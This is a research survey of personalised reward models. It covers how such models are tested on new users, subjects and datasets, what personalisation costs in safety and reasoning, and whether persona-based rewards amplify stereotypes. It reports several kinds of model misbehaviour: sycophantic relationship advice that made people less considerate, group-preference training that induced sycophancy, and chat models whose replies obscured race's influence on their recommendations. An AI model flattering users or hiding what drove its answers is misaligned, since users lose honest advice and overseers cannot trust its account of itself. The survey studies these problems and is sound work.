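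The human test in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) has the same limitation and a much smaller effect. Three volunteers saw a stated preference and chose the answer that fitted it better. Across both of the paper's settings, the new method won 90 comparisons against ordinary persona prompting, lost 66 and tied 40, a lead that is not quite statistically significant.

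### A tool tested by the people it describes

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* introduces MyScholarQA, a research assistant that infers a profile from papers a researcher selects, suggests ways to tailor a report and writes it. Users can correct the profile and reject suggestions before the tool writes the report. In 90-minute interviews, 21 people tried the tool on their own interests and found 73% of its profiles, suggestions and reports satisfactory.

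They also pointed out nine kinds of flaw that the automatic tests had missed, including profiles that overstated a person's expertise and suggestions that drifted away from the question to match the profile. Only the person profiled can easily spot overstated expertise. An outsider who sees a method in two of a researcher's papers may believe the claim that the researcher is an expert in it, but the researcher knows that a co-author did that part.

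In an earlier trial, five users liked personalised and generic suggestions about equally often, around 60% of the time. AI judges that read a simulated user's papers chose the personalised suggestions in more than 90% of comparisons, but they had the easier task of deciding which suggestions matched the profile. All five users preferred the personalised reports to generic ones, but they had been able to edit the profiles and choose the suggestions, and having that control may explain some of their preference.

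### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

Suppose a man tells an assistant that he has fallen out with his sister and asks whether he was right. In answer A, the assistant agrees with him and says he deserves better. In answer B, it sympathises but asks how the argument might have looked to her. He picks A. If he chose freely, the label is as direct as a preference label can be. It shows that he preferred A when he read it, but he hasn't yet spoken to his sister, so it can't show which answer would serve him better.

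Experiments suggest that the difference matters. *Tailored to you*, by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), describes studies in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict, and repeated exposure to it affected their satisfaction with their social lives. A reward model trained on the brother's choice would favour that kind of advice.

One could object that he is an adult and may have wanted comfort. Researchers who overrule his choice would be substituting their own idea of what is good for him, as an annotator choosing on his behalf would. But his choice may conflict with other views he holds. Some PRISM participants wrote that an AI should be candid, or should not pretend to be a person, and a developer could give such statements weight when someone's quick choices contradict them. A developer could also ask him again after he has talked to his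 sister, when he would know more and still be judging for himself.

Few studies follow people for long enough to do this. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran a five-day trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person a version that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a summary of the person's answers to a long survey, or one with no personal information. Each participant used only one version and did not choose between answers side by side, so the trial was more like ordinary use than PRISM-X.

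How competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. Personalisation did affect how they shared information and how receptive they were to advice, and these effects differed between the memory and survey versions. Talking to the AI could also influence people's willingness to seek advice from other humans, and a rating of a single answer would not measure any of these changes.

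Akbulut and colleagues review an earlier long-running experiment in which memory also had mixed effects. Giving the AI access to past chats did not make it more likeable or improve people's emotional health, but it did make them more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

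## New users, new subjects and new datasets

Everyone who judged the personal model in PRISM-X had earlier supplied ratings to train it. A commercial assistant also gets new users, and its existing users ask about new subjects. A benchmark score indicates how well a model will handle these cases only if the researchers tested it on users and subjects left out of the training data.

### Four kinds of test

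| What is new in the test | What to keep out of training | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from a known user | Whole conversations, preferably the latest | An answer that appears in both a training pair and a test pair |
| The user | All the user's choices, except a few that the model reads as examples | Other people's verdicts on the same two answers |
| The subject | All the user's conversations about it | Follow-up turns, or a persona written from the full history |
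| The dataset | Everything in the second dataset | Prompts or answers from a shared source |

The first kind of leak can easily occur in PRISM, where each opening answer can appear in three pairs. If a researcher splits pairs at random between training and testing, the model may be tested on an answer it has already learned the user disliked. Ryan and colleagues avoid this in PersonalRewardBench by testing on each user's latest conversations.

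Testing on new users means dividing the people as well. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) splits 1,287 PRISM participants into two equal groups and trains on one. Each person in the other group supplies a few choices for the model to adapt to and some more for the test. What counts as "a few" varies widely: the same paper gives the model 50 pairs from each new TL;DR worker, about seven times as many as the median Chatbot Arena user has in PersonalRewardBench. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports accuracy for known users, new users and the average of the two, which is useful because a good average can hide poor results for new users.

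When several users judged the same answers, as in TL;DR and part of Community Alignment, a researcher has to hold out prompts as well as users. Otherwise, the model may have seen ten other people's judgements of a pair before it predicts the new user's. PersonalRewardBench has a milder problem of this kind. Ryan and colleagues trained their pooled model on everything except the test users' final choices, so its training data included those users' earlier conversations.

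Testing on new subjects is harder because few people in these datasets discuss many subjects. PRISM's conversation types allow a rough test, in which a researcher could learn a participant's preferences from the open-ended conversations and try to predict them in the controversial ones. PRISM-X ran a test of this kind with new conversations about wellbeing, and the trained models kept most of their lead.

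Testing on another dataset usually changes the users, the subjects and the way people judged the answers all at once. It is the most demanding test, but a low score doesn't show which change caused it.

### Gains depend on disagreement

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. P-SOUPS is synthetic, and its six users have opposite preferences in expertise, informativeness or style. They also used eight simulated users from PersonalLLM, each of which is a single existing reward model, and the five most active workers from TL;DR. The table shows average accuracy with the most training data.

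| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User's ID added to the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Three similar past choices added to the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Learned user vectors | 86% | 88% | 68% |

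Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains a small network on many users to predict a person's next choices from labelled examples of their earlier choices. The method in the last row is a reward-model version of P-RLHF.

On P-SOUPS, users' opposing preferences cancel out in the pooled model, which does no better than guessing. Learned user vectors score 37 points higher than the pooled model on P-SOUPS, but only 4 points higher on TL;DR. Adding a user ID to the prompt did not help on P-SOUPS, although in principle an ID identifies the user as well as a vector does. Giving the language model a user's past choices worked poorly, but this result may be out of date because the model was Llama 2 7B. Ryan and colleagues later found that a 70-billion-parameter model did benefit from such examples.

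Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between how consistent users are and how well a pooled model predicts their preferences. In P-SOUPS, the majority vote matches each user's choice 51% to 59% of the time, and users never contradict themselves, so the gap is at least 41 points. In TL;DR, the majority vote matches each worker's choice 81% to 87% of the time. If workers are at most 90% consistent, the gap is about 3 to 9 points at most. It may be slightly larger, because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority.

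On TL;DR, the pooled model scored 64%, far below the 81% to 87% that a perfect predictor of the majority vote would reach. A developer with data like this would probably gain more from a better general model than from personalisation.

The ranking changed with less data. With 1,000 training samples, the separate models scored 74% on P-SOUPS and the learned vectors only 55%. On TL;DR, both were slightly worse than the pooled model. Each PRISM participant gave only about 49 ratings, far fewer than 1,000.

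### Users who disagree with the majority

One of the eight PersonalLLM users agrees with the majority vote only 33% of the time. Dong and colleagues report each method's accuracy for this user separately.

| Method | Average of all eight users | The dissenting user |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 72% | 35% |
| VPL | 72% | 35% |
| GPO | 72% | 81% |
| Separate model for each user | 81% | 71% |
| Learned user vectors | 84% | 57% |

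The learned vectors have the best average, but for the user who most needs personalisation they score 14 points below a separate model. Sharing data across users seems to pull predictions for this user towards everyone else's preferences. GPO does best for this user but falls below 50% for two of the other seven. VPL's figures are identical to the pooled model's for every user, so either it learned nothing about individuals here or someone copied a row by mistake.

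Zhang, Lin and colleagues checked P-GenRM for a similar weakness by sorting PRISM users' inferred preferences into groups. The groups ranged from 18 to 930 test cases, and accuracy ranged from 58% to 75%. Giving every group equal weight barely changed the average, which suggests that P-GenRM does not do much worse on small groups overall. But this does not show how well it predicts choices that differ from the majority's, because people with a rare preference, such as a love of jokes about trains, may still choose the same answers as everyone else most of the time.

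### A few choices from a new user

Dong and colleagues also tested new PersonalLLM users. The pooled model scored 74%. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%, and fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's choices lowered its accuracy slightly. GPO reached 83% with 30 pairs and 85% with 100, matching a separate model trained on the user's full data.

GPO has done much worse with real people. In Ryan and colleagues' tests on PersonalRewardBench, it scored 54% to 58%, while the pooled model scored 62% to 71%. The real users supplied fewer choices, and their preferences don't follow a fixed formula. PersonalLLM may also make adaptation look easy because its users are so consistent that every example is reliable.

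Ryan and colleagues found that SynthesizeMe gained about 0.8 points per extra choice on Chatbot Arena between 2 and 15 choices, or about 10 points in total. Five choices were enough to beat the same judge with no user information. However, each result includes only users who had at least that many choices, so the results for 15 choices come from a small number of heavy users, who may be easier to predict for other reasons. Testing those same users with 2, 5 and 10 choices would show whether the gain comes from the extra choices or from the change in users.

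P-GenRM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose much more suddenly:

| Past choices per user | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 64.6% | 72.7% | 72.5% |

With one or two choices, it was less accurate than the pooled model, which scored 67.2%. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that it takes at least three choices to see whether someone is consistent. That is plausible, though it would be surprising if the model really learned nothing from a fourth choice.

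P-GenRM can also use data from similar users, which should help with new users. On PersonalRewardBench, however, using this data added little beyond repeated evaluations based on the user's own history.

The researchers then tested P-GenRM on LaMP-QA, whose users and questions were both new to it. Six language models answered the questions, and three models, including two of those six, graded the answers against the users' rubrics. Each reward model scored the same answers after reading three of the user's past posts. The researchers used each reward model's total scores to rank the six language models, then measured how well that ranking correlated with the one from the rubrics. P-GenRM's average correlation was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for the much larger Qwen3-235B and 0.581 for SynthesizeMe.

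They describe this as strong generalisation to new users, but the test hardly measures personalisation. A reward model could rank the six language models correctly by recognising which ones write better answers in general, while misjudging what many individual users prefer. P-GenRM's lead over Qwen3-235B is also tiny. With six models to rank, the correlation can only change in steps of about 0.057, and P-GenRM was one step ahead in two subject areas and one step behind in the third.

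### What training costs in safety and reasoning

A reward model that adapts to users may lose other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model and trained it further on each dataset. Before this training, the model already scored well on RewardBench, a general test of whether a reward model prefers safe answers and correct reasoning.

| Training | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
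| TL;DR, pooled | 87% | 83% |
| TL;DR, separate models | 93% | 84% |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM, separate models | 88% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% |

They call the losses a "personalization tax" and warn of a decline of up to 20%. But on every dataset, the pooled model lost more than the separate models. On P-SOUPS, it lost 22 points on safety while learning nothing useful about the users. The losses therefore seem to come mainly from further training on data that doesn't teach safety or reasoning, and contradictory labels may make them worse.

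The loss of safety and reasoning ability still matters to developers, because personalising in this way requires training on users' choices. Mixing general safety and reasoning examples into the training data might reduce the loss. Dong and colleagues' comparison suggests that training on the same choices pooled across users would be no safer.

### From Chatbot Arena to Personalized RewardBench

Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena users' choices and tested them on Personalized RewardBench. In the main test, which used Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, accuracy ranged from 49% to 68% across methods and subject areas. PAL's accuracy was close to chance in all three areas, at 48.8%, 49.3% and 51.5%. The table gives averages across the three areas and shows the effect of adding a short persona summary.

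| Method | 8B, no summary | 8B, summary | 3B, no summary | 3B, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 59.2% | 61.1% | 70.4% | 68.5% |
| GPO | 64.3% | 65.3% | 64.0% | 66.1% |
| VPL | 64.2% | 66.6% | 54.9% | 56.3% |
| PAL | 49.9% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 52.7% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.2% | 59.9% | 69.3% | 67.1% |

A plain Bradley-Terry model without the summary scored highest in the table. Adding the summary raised PAL's score by five points on one base model and lowered it by six on the other, so its near-chance score may reflect this set-up more than the method.

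Ma and colleagues describe one set of results as "without profile", but they explain in the appendix that the plain model and SynthesizeMe still received some text about the user in that condition. For those two methods, the table therefore shows only the effect of adding a summary.

The methods also lacked the data they were designed to use, because each person in Personalized RewardBench has one question and no recorded choices between answers. VPL normally infers a user's vector from labelled pairs, but here it used a description instead. PAL normally fits weights to each user's choices, so the researchers added a network that predicts the weights from the user's five most recent posts. SynthesizeMe could no longer check its hypotheses about a user against past choices.

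*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) has the same problem with LaMP-QA, the source of these questions, so it compares personalised reward models on XRec, where the same users reappear. On XRec, a ranking model that read only a user's past content did about as well as VPL, which used labelled choices. The comparison measured word overlap with a reference text, so the result may not hold for people's preferences.

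Ma and colleagues' test therefore shows that these models, once adapted to read profiles, do not transfer well to rubric-based labels. It can't show how well they would work for a new user who had made ten choices.

### Datasets that reward opposite traits

Poor transfer is less surprising given how much preferences differ between datasets. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, studied seven of the datasets with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recurring features. A language model described each feature, and the researchers calculated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

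Informality and flippant jokes both helped answers on Reddit and Chatbot Arena. In the researchers' comparison, however, the strongest effect for PRISM was a dislike of informality, and flippant jokes hurt answers in Anthropic's dataset. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, often because people chose an unsafe answer instead. In Anthropic's data, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points.

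A personalised model can exploit these differences without learning anything about individuals. Suppose a researcher combines two datasets of equal size. In one, people choose the more informal answer 65% of the time, and in the other they do so 35% of the time. A pooled model that uses only informality scores 50%. A model whose user vectors record only each person's dataset scores 65%, and the extra 15 points look like successful personalisation. To check, the researcher could give each user the vector of someone else from the same dataset. If accuracy stays at 65%, the model has learned only which dataset each person came from.

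Some of the differences come from the answers users were shown. PRISM and Community Alignment used the same instruction for conversations about values, but PRISM's answers differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage, while Community Alignment's differ more in content. Movva and colleagues call the traits that vary between a dataset's answers its "measurable preferences".

The answers users choose between can also make them appear to have preferences they don't hold. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability cut an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Given a few such choices, a personalised model could score environmental advice lower even when the user asks how to insulate her house, where that advice is relevant.

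Movva and colleagues also looked for traits on which individual annotators in Community Alignment differ. The clearest by far was a preference for paragraphs or bullet points. Most annotators preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% leaned towards paragraphs. The researchers fitted a general model to the less active annotators, then adjusted only this feature for each more active annotator, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved predictions by about 1.1 points on AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 50%. The gain is small, but it applies to new users and comes from a trait that the researchers can name. A developer could also use this method to personalise formatting without personalising political content.

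### The same person in another situation

A person's preferences may also change with their circumstances. Zhang, Lin and colleagues give the example of someone who wants brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. What someone already knows and what they plan to do with the answer matter too. For example, a doctor may want technical detail about a drug but a simple explanation of her tax bill.

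A fixed profile tends to record a user's most common preference. Suppose a user wants short answers in 80% of her conversations and detailed ones when she is making a large purchase. The profile "likes short answers" predicts 80% of her choices if the test has the same mix of conversations, but none of them if the test covers only large purchases. A random selection of her conversations would make the profile look fairly accurate, even though it leaves out part of what she prefers.

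P-GenRM is meant to solve this by writing a new persona for each question. Zhang, Lin and colleagues show two personas it wrote for the same PRISM participant, one for a request for music recommendations and the other for a question about whether people are responsible for immoral actions.

| Criterion | Music | Moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 30 | 30 |
| Factual accuracy | 20 | 25 |
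| Clear writing | 15 | 20 |
| Creativity and variety | 20 | – |
| Philosophical engagement | – | 15 |
| Values | 10 | 5 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 |

The changes are sensible, but most follow from the question. Almost anyone would want variety in a list of songs and some philosophy in an answer about moral responsibility. The written reasoning is also unreliable. According to it, the user's weight for values "jumps to 30" on ethical topics, but the assigned weight is 5. Nobody asked the participant whether either set of weights was right.

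The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 either a fixed persona from SynthesizeMe or instructions to write a new one for each question. The new personas raised accuracy from 67.7% to 69.1% on Chatbot Arena, a gain within the margin of error, and from 58.5% to 63.9% on PRISM. However, the prompt for writing new personas also has space for the user's stated wishes and ratings of what matters, which PRISM collected, so some of the gain on PRISM may come from that extra information.

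Even a persona written for each question can reflect only what the model is told. A user might ask "How do I change a tyre?" out of curiosity or while stuck beside a motorway, and she may want a different answer in each case. The preference datasets record her choice but not where she was or why she asked, so a change in what she needed looks like inconsistency. Researchers could measure how often this happens by asking people, when they choose an answer, what they needed it for.

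## Whether persona-based rewards amplify stereotypes

Personas often mention someone's age, religion, nationality or job. A reward model can use these facts to guess what the person likes, and sometimes the guess will be a stereotype. The model may treat a group's tendency as the preference of every member, and optimising an assistant against its scores may then widen the differences in how the assistant responds to each group.

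### From a difference in taste to a difference in treatment

Suppose groups X and Y are the same size, and 60% of people in X prefer answer A to answer B, compared with 45% in Y. A developer who knows nothing about individual users does best by giving everyone A, which satisfies 52.5% of them. A model given only each user's group does best by giving A to everyone in X and B to everyone in Y. That satisfies 60% of X and 55% of Y, or 57.5% overall.

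Satisfaction has risen by five points, but everyone in X now gets A and everyone in Y gets B, although the groups' preferences differ by only 15 points. Nothing changes for X. If each group has 100 people, 55 people in Y now get the answer they prefer, while the other 45, who would have been happy with A, get B because of their group.

This can happen even when the reward model matches the choices accurately. If it learns from them with the Bradley-Terry loss, it scores A 0.41 higher than the other answer for X and 0.20 lower for Y, which correctly reproduces the 60% and 45%. The jump to 100 points comes from always picking the higher-scoring answer, as best-of-N does.

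Reinforcement learning may stop short of that because it usually penalises drifting from the original model. If the original model writes A and B equally often, the ideal trained model writes A with probability σ(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

| How the assistant chooses | X gets A | Y gets A | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 100% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 60% | 45% | 51.3% |
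| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 | 98% | 12% | 56.7% |
| Always the higher score | 100% | 0% | 57.5% |

With β at 1, the difference in treatment between groups equals the difference in their tastes, but fewer people are satisfied than if everyone got A, because the model is in effect handing out answers at random within each group. A developer who looks only at average satisfaction will therefore prefer the most unequal treatment.

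Personalising on a mistaken belief about a group can satisfy fewer people than giving everyone the same answer. Suppose that 55% of Y really prefer A, but the training data suggest 45%. Giving everyone A would satisfy 57.5% of people, while giving Y answer B would lower that to 52.5%. The ten-point error about Y turns an expected five-point gain from personalising into a five-point loss.

### Three ways in for stereotypes

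Annotators who choose on behalf of a persona may each pick the response they think most such people would prefer. For example, if 60% of people who fit a persona prefer response A and 40% prefer B, nine annotators who know that the group leans towards A may all choose A. The label would then not reflect the other 40%.

Filtering for agreement can have a similar effect even when annotators vary. Suppose that, over many similar pairs, each annotator independently picks A 60% of the time. If a benchmark keeps only the pairs on which at least eight of nine annotators agree, as PersonaFeedback's cut-off seems to require, A is the chosen answer in 95% of the remaining pairs. A reward model would then score best by predicting that nearly everyone in the group prefers A.

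When a profile is sparse, like those that Dong, Hu and Collier described, a language model that has to write or choose an answer may fill the gaps with stereotypes about the person's age or job. In the training pairs that Tao and colleagues made, the preferred answer is always the one that GPT-4o-mini wrote from a persona. If GPT-4o-mini wrote answers for a retired teacher as if she were bad with computers, a reward model trained on those pairs would learn to favour such answers.

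New users are vulnerable to stereotyping because a model has little information about them beyond their persona. Suppose people pick the kind of answer they prefer nine times out of ten, and a new user from X picks B. The chance that she prefers A should fall from 60% to 14%. But if the model has learned from filtered labels that 95% of X prefer A, its estimate falls only to 68%, and it keeps giving her A. Picking B a second time would bring the estimate below 50%, but she can't do that if the assistant has stopped offering B.

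Not every personalised model pulls new users towards a demographic group. The P-DPO model that Kirk and colleagues trained uses its generic vectors for new users instead of guessing their tastes from their nationality, although those with unusual tastes will still get answers that suit the majority.

*PAFO* (2026) tries to help such people by training a specialised reward model for each of several groups, arranged from minority to majority preferences. It then trains a single model to reproduce the specialised models' score gaps. This final model doesn't need information about which group a user belongs to.

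### How chat models respond to identity cues

Most of the evidence on stereotyping comes from chat models. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked seven such models to recommend American universities, or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. The 120,000 requests came from invented users who stated their race, hinted at it or left it out. The researchers used government statistics to calculate the share of people in each recommended place who were of the user's race.

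Stating a race strongly affected the recommendations for everyone except White users. A Black user who said "keep in mind, I am Black" got recommendations for neighbourhoods with more Black residents, which may be what such a user wanted. But mentioning something associated with a racial group, such as a particular sport or charity, also shifted the recommendations, though by less. Dialect had little effect. When the researchers asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the models' replies tended to obscure its influence.

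The recommendations were also much less varied than the places where people live. In the most extreme case, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents. As in the A and B example, a group with varied lives gets nearly uniform advice. However, recommendations for White users were also much less varied than the places where White people live, so some of the narrowing probably comes from models naming the same few well-known places to everybody.

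How a model learns about someone's identity matters a great deal. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues to the same identity. Four gave either a name or an explicit statement of the trait, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were a real conversation from PRISM and a conversation written by a language model. They used ten personas defined by gender, race or age, and asked seven chat models 1,666 questions about medical and legal advice, salaries, politics and personal disputes.

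The choice of cue affected whether results differed significantly between personas, even though results under any two cues had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.96. Most of that agreement comes from the questions themselves, since a model that recommends seeing a doctor for chest pain will usually do so whoever asks. The researchers therefore tested each cue for significant differences between personas across 24 combinations of task and trait. A name in the system prompt produced them in only one combination, real conversations in nine, and a user's explicit statement in 20. Another cue produced exactly the same differences as the real conversations in only two of those nine combinations.

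The type of cue sometimes also changed which group scored higher. In judging who was at fault in personal disputes and in writing about political issues, Black personas tended to score higher than White ones when the cue was a conversation, and lower when it was an explicit statement. The results for real conversations are less certain, because each persona had only five conversations and the researchers did not control the topics.

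A written persona is most like an explicit statement, which was the cue that changed the answers most often. A benchmark that uses written personas may therefore overstate how much an assistant would stereotype people in ordinary chats, where people rarely list their demographic traits.

Leaving demographic traits out of a persona doesn't necessarily prevent stereotyping, because a model may infer them from other details. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, wrote 14,000 artificial conversations in which users discussed foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically associated with particular groups. They examined the internal states of three small chat models and found that all three inferred users' demographic traits from these stereotypes, especially gender and race.

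For some groups, this happened even when users had stated a different identity at the start. For example, when a man talked about designing clothes, Gemma 2 treated him as a woman. Adjusting the model's internal states towards the stated identity largely corrected this. A persona that lists favourite foods and hobbies could thus lead a model to assume a gender or race that the persona doesn't state.

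### Whether the differences are larger than real ones

Groups do differ, so a model that answers differently for different groups isn't necessarily exaggerating. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with those of real people. The study gave seven chat models the age, education, occupation and similar details of each of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, then asked the models to answer 55 of the survey's questions.

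The profiles improved accuracy for five of the seven models. The average correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and a person's real answers rose from 0.584 to 0.613. But in 81% of cases, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's group than that person's own answers were. The answers of another member of the group would be closer about 50% of the time. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models replace individuals with group prototypes.

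This measure alone can't show that a model is doing anything wrong. If a model knows only someone's group, its best guess is the group's typical answer, so even a perfect predictor would score close to 100%. A better test of exaggeration is how far apart the groups are in the models' answers compared with their real ones:

| Model | With a profile | With a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 1.77 | 1.25 |
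| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.40 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.48 |

A ratio of 1 means the model's groups differ as much as the real ones. With a profile, four models clearly exaggerated the differences, two were close to reality, and the smallest Llama model understated them.

Conversations reduced the ratio for every model, which Zhong and colleagues take as a reason to personalise from dialogue instead of demographic labels. But an AI system wrote these conversations from the same demographic profiles, so they contained no real information about the person's values. Five of the seven models also became less accurate, so they may have moved away from the group's typical answers without getting closer to the individual's. A check with 80 real PRISM conversations found a similar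 move in three of four models, but it too measured only distance from the group, not accuracy.

Other studies disagree about whether models exaggerate. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 identities and found that the models misrepresented groups and understated how much their members vary. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one fact in a survey respondent's profile, such as whether the person was a manager, and measured how much the model's answers changed. According to the follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the answers of the 37 language models in that test changed by about as much as the answers of real managers and other employees differ. Whether a model exaggerates seems to depend on the model and the trait.

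### Tests on reward models

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on reward models. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a Black or a White person, or a woman or a man. They focused on 1,737 pairs where race or gender should make no difference to the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model answered each prompt 16 times, and Skywork, a widely used general reward model, scored every answer under both versions of the prompt. For this test, the researchers kept only answers that could stay word for word the same under both versions.

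An identical answer scored higher under the White version of the prompt in 69% of cases and under the male version in 74%. A fixed bonus for one version has no effect on training, because training compares only answers to the same prompt. Training is affected if the reward model favours different answers for different people, and it did so slightly. When the prompt changed from female to male, answers written for the male prompt gained 0.38 points, while answers written for the female prompt gained only 0.09.

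If a "male" and a "female" answer were otherwise equally good, this difference would make the reward model give the male answer a 54% chance of winning under the male prompt and 46% under the female prompt. This 8-point gap is smaller than the 15-point gap between X and Y.

Demir and colleagues then tested how optimisation affects such a gap. They used reinforcement learning on Skywork's scores to train a small language model that had only seen text that never mentioned people, and so treated the groups almost identically. Its answers became more helpful overall but differed more between groups. Its yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, also differed more by race and gender. Under a given group's prompt, Skywork scored the answers written for that group barely higher than the others before training, but clearly higher afterwards.

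The researchers tried four corrections. The most successful swaps words such as "he" and "she" in the answers written for each group, then scores both sets under the same prompt so that training can penalise any remaining difference. All four slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it. Even after one of the less successful corrections, when asked about saving money, the model gave a White user general advice on budgeting and pointed a Black user to Black-led banks and churches.

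The biased model also looked unbiased on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. A benchmark that only tests how a reward model chooses between two ready-made answers could also miss the bias.

The experiment supports the second part of the concern, that training can widen a small difference. It is weaker evidence about personas, because Skywork wasn't built to personalise and the researchers decided, without asking users, which requests should get the same answer. Some people who mention their race may want advice that takes it into account.

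Other studies have found that reward models respond inconsistently to identity. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that reward models differ in how much they reward stereotyped statements. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) gave reward models the same answer with different psychological profiles of the user. One model gave its highest scores when the profile described a vulnerable user, while another gave its lowest scores for that same profile. The profiles were not demographic, but the result suggests that a developer's choice of reward model could disadvantage some users. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) also found racial and gender differences in reward models for images.

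### Training on a group's most common answer

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained language models directly on group preferences. They used questions from US opinion surveys to make preference pairs for 13 groups, such as Democrats, women and people on low incomes. The chosen reply always argued for the group's most common answer, and the rejected reply argued for another. They left out questions on which all the groups being compared had the same most common answer.

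This means the training labels already contain the jump from 60% to 100%. A group that splits 51 to 49 produces the same 30 pairs as one that splits 95 to 5, and every pair favours the majority. The researchers trained separate versions of four chat models for each group.

On questions where groups had different favourites, the original models picked a given group's favourite 29.1% of the time. After DPO on one group's preferences, they picked that group's favourite 40.6% of the time and another group's 28.0%, a gap of 12.6 points. Naming the group in the prompt, without training, produced a gap of only two points.

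Zhao and colleagues looked only at each model's top answer and made no claim about variety within groups, so their results don't show whether the models differed more than real Democrats and Republicans do. They also used DPO instead of training a reward model. No published study appears to have trained a reward model on a persona benchmark and then measured whether different groups' answers moved further apart than their real preferences.

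### When group information helps

Ignoring a user's group can also favour one group over another. Kantharuban and colleagues found that recommendations for users who did not mention race closely resembled those for White users. White users therefore got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, while other users had to reveal theirs to get recommendations that took it into account. In the A and B example, giving everyone A also favours X.

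For some requests, the correct answer depends on race or gender, for instance because a health risk differs. Demir and colleagues identified 379 pairs of such prompts. They applied their corrections only to requests where race and gender should not affect the answer, and the model continued to use demographic information when the answer depended on it.

But for ordinary preferences between answers, the benefit seems small. Adding demographics raised o3's accuracy on PRISM by only about one point, and PRISM-X participants gave low ratings to the models whose prompts included such details. A developer loses little by leaving out a trait that barely helps predict what people choose.

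Tao and colleagues screened the personas in PersonaFeedback. They also avoided writing questions from complete personas, because such questions tended to be stereotyped. These steps make the personas and questions more believable, but an annotator can still choose a stereotyped answer for a believable persona.

Learning from a person's own choices is a more promising alternative and requires no group label. In the A and B example, giving each person the kind of answer they picked last time would satisfy 90% of them, compared with 57.5% if the answer were chosen by group label. Real questions are rarely so alike, and a user's earlier choices may not help predict the current one. But even a few relevant choices should be stronger evidence of what a user prefers than a demographic trait.

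### Changing the label and keeping the choices

A researcher could test how much a reward model relies on a group label by changing only the label. The prompt, the two answers and the user's past choices would stay the same. In the A and B example, a model that weighed the evidence correctly would give these estimates:

| What the model knows | Chance of preferring A, labelled X | Chance of preferring A, labelled Y |
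|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 60% | 45% |
| The label and one choice of B | 14% | 8% |
| The label and one choice of A | 93% | 88% |

The label should shift the estimate by 15 points when the model has no other information, but by only five or six after one relevant choice. With that choice included, the label should no longer change which answer scores higher. If it still does, the model is giving the group too much weight. The researcher could also keep the label and reverse the past choices, which should change the scores a great deal.

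The correct size of the shift would have to come from real data. Community Alignment is suitable because it has shared prompts and many choices per person. A researcher could find people from two countries whose past choices were similar, and measure how often they disagreed about a new pair of responses. If the reward model's estimates differed by more than that when only the country changed, the model would be exaggerating the difference between the countries. The most useful cases would be people whose past choices went against those of their group.

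The results of Weeber and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several cues, such as a name, a stated trait and a conversation. A model might also infer the group from past choices, so a small shift wouldn't prove that it ignores group membership. A model that uses only learned vectors has no label to change, so the researcher could instead check whether people with similar choices but different backgrounds get similar scores.

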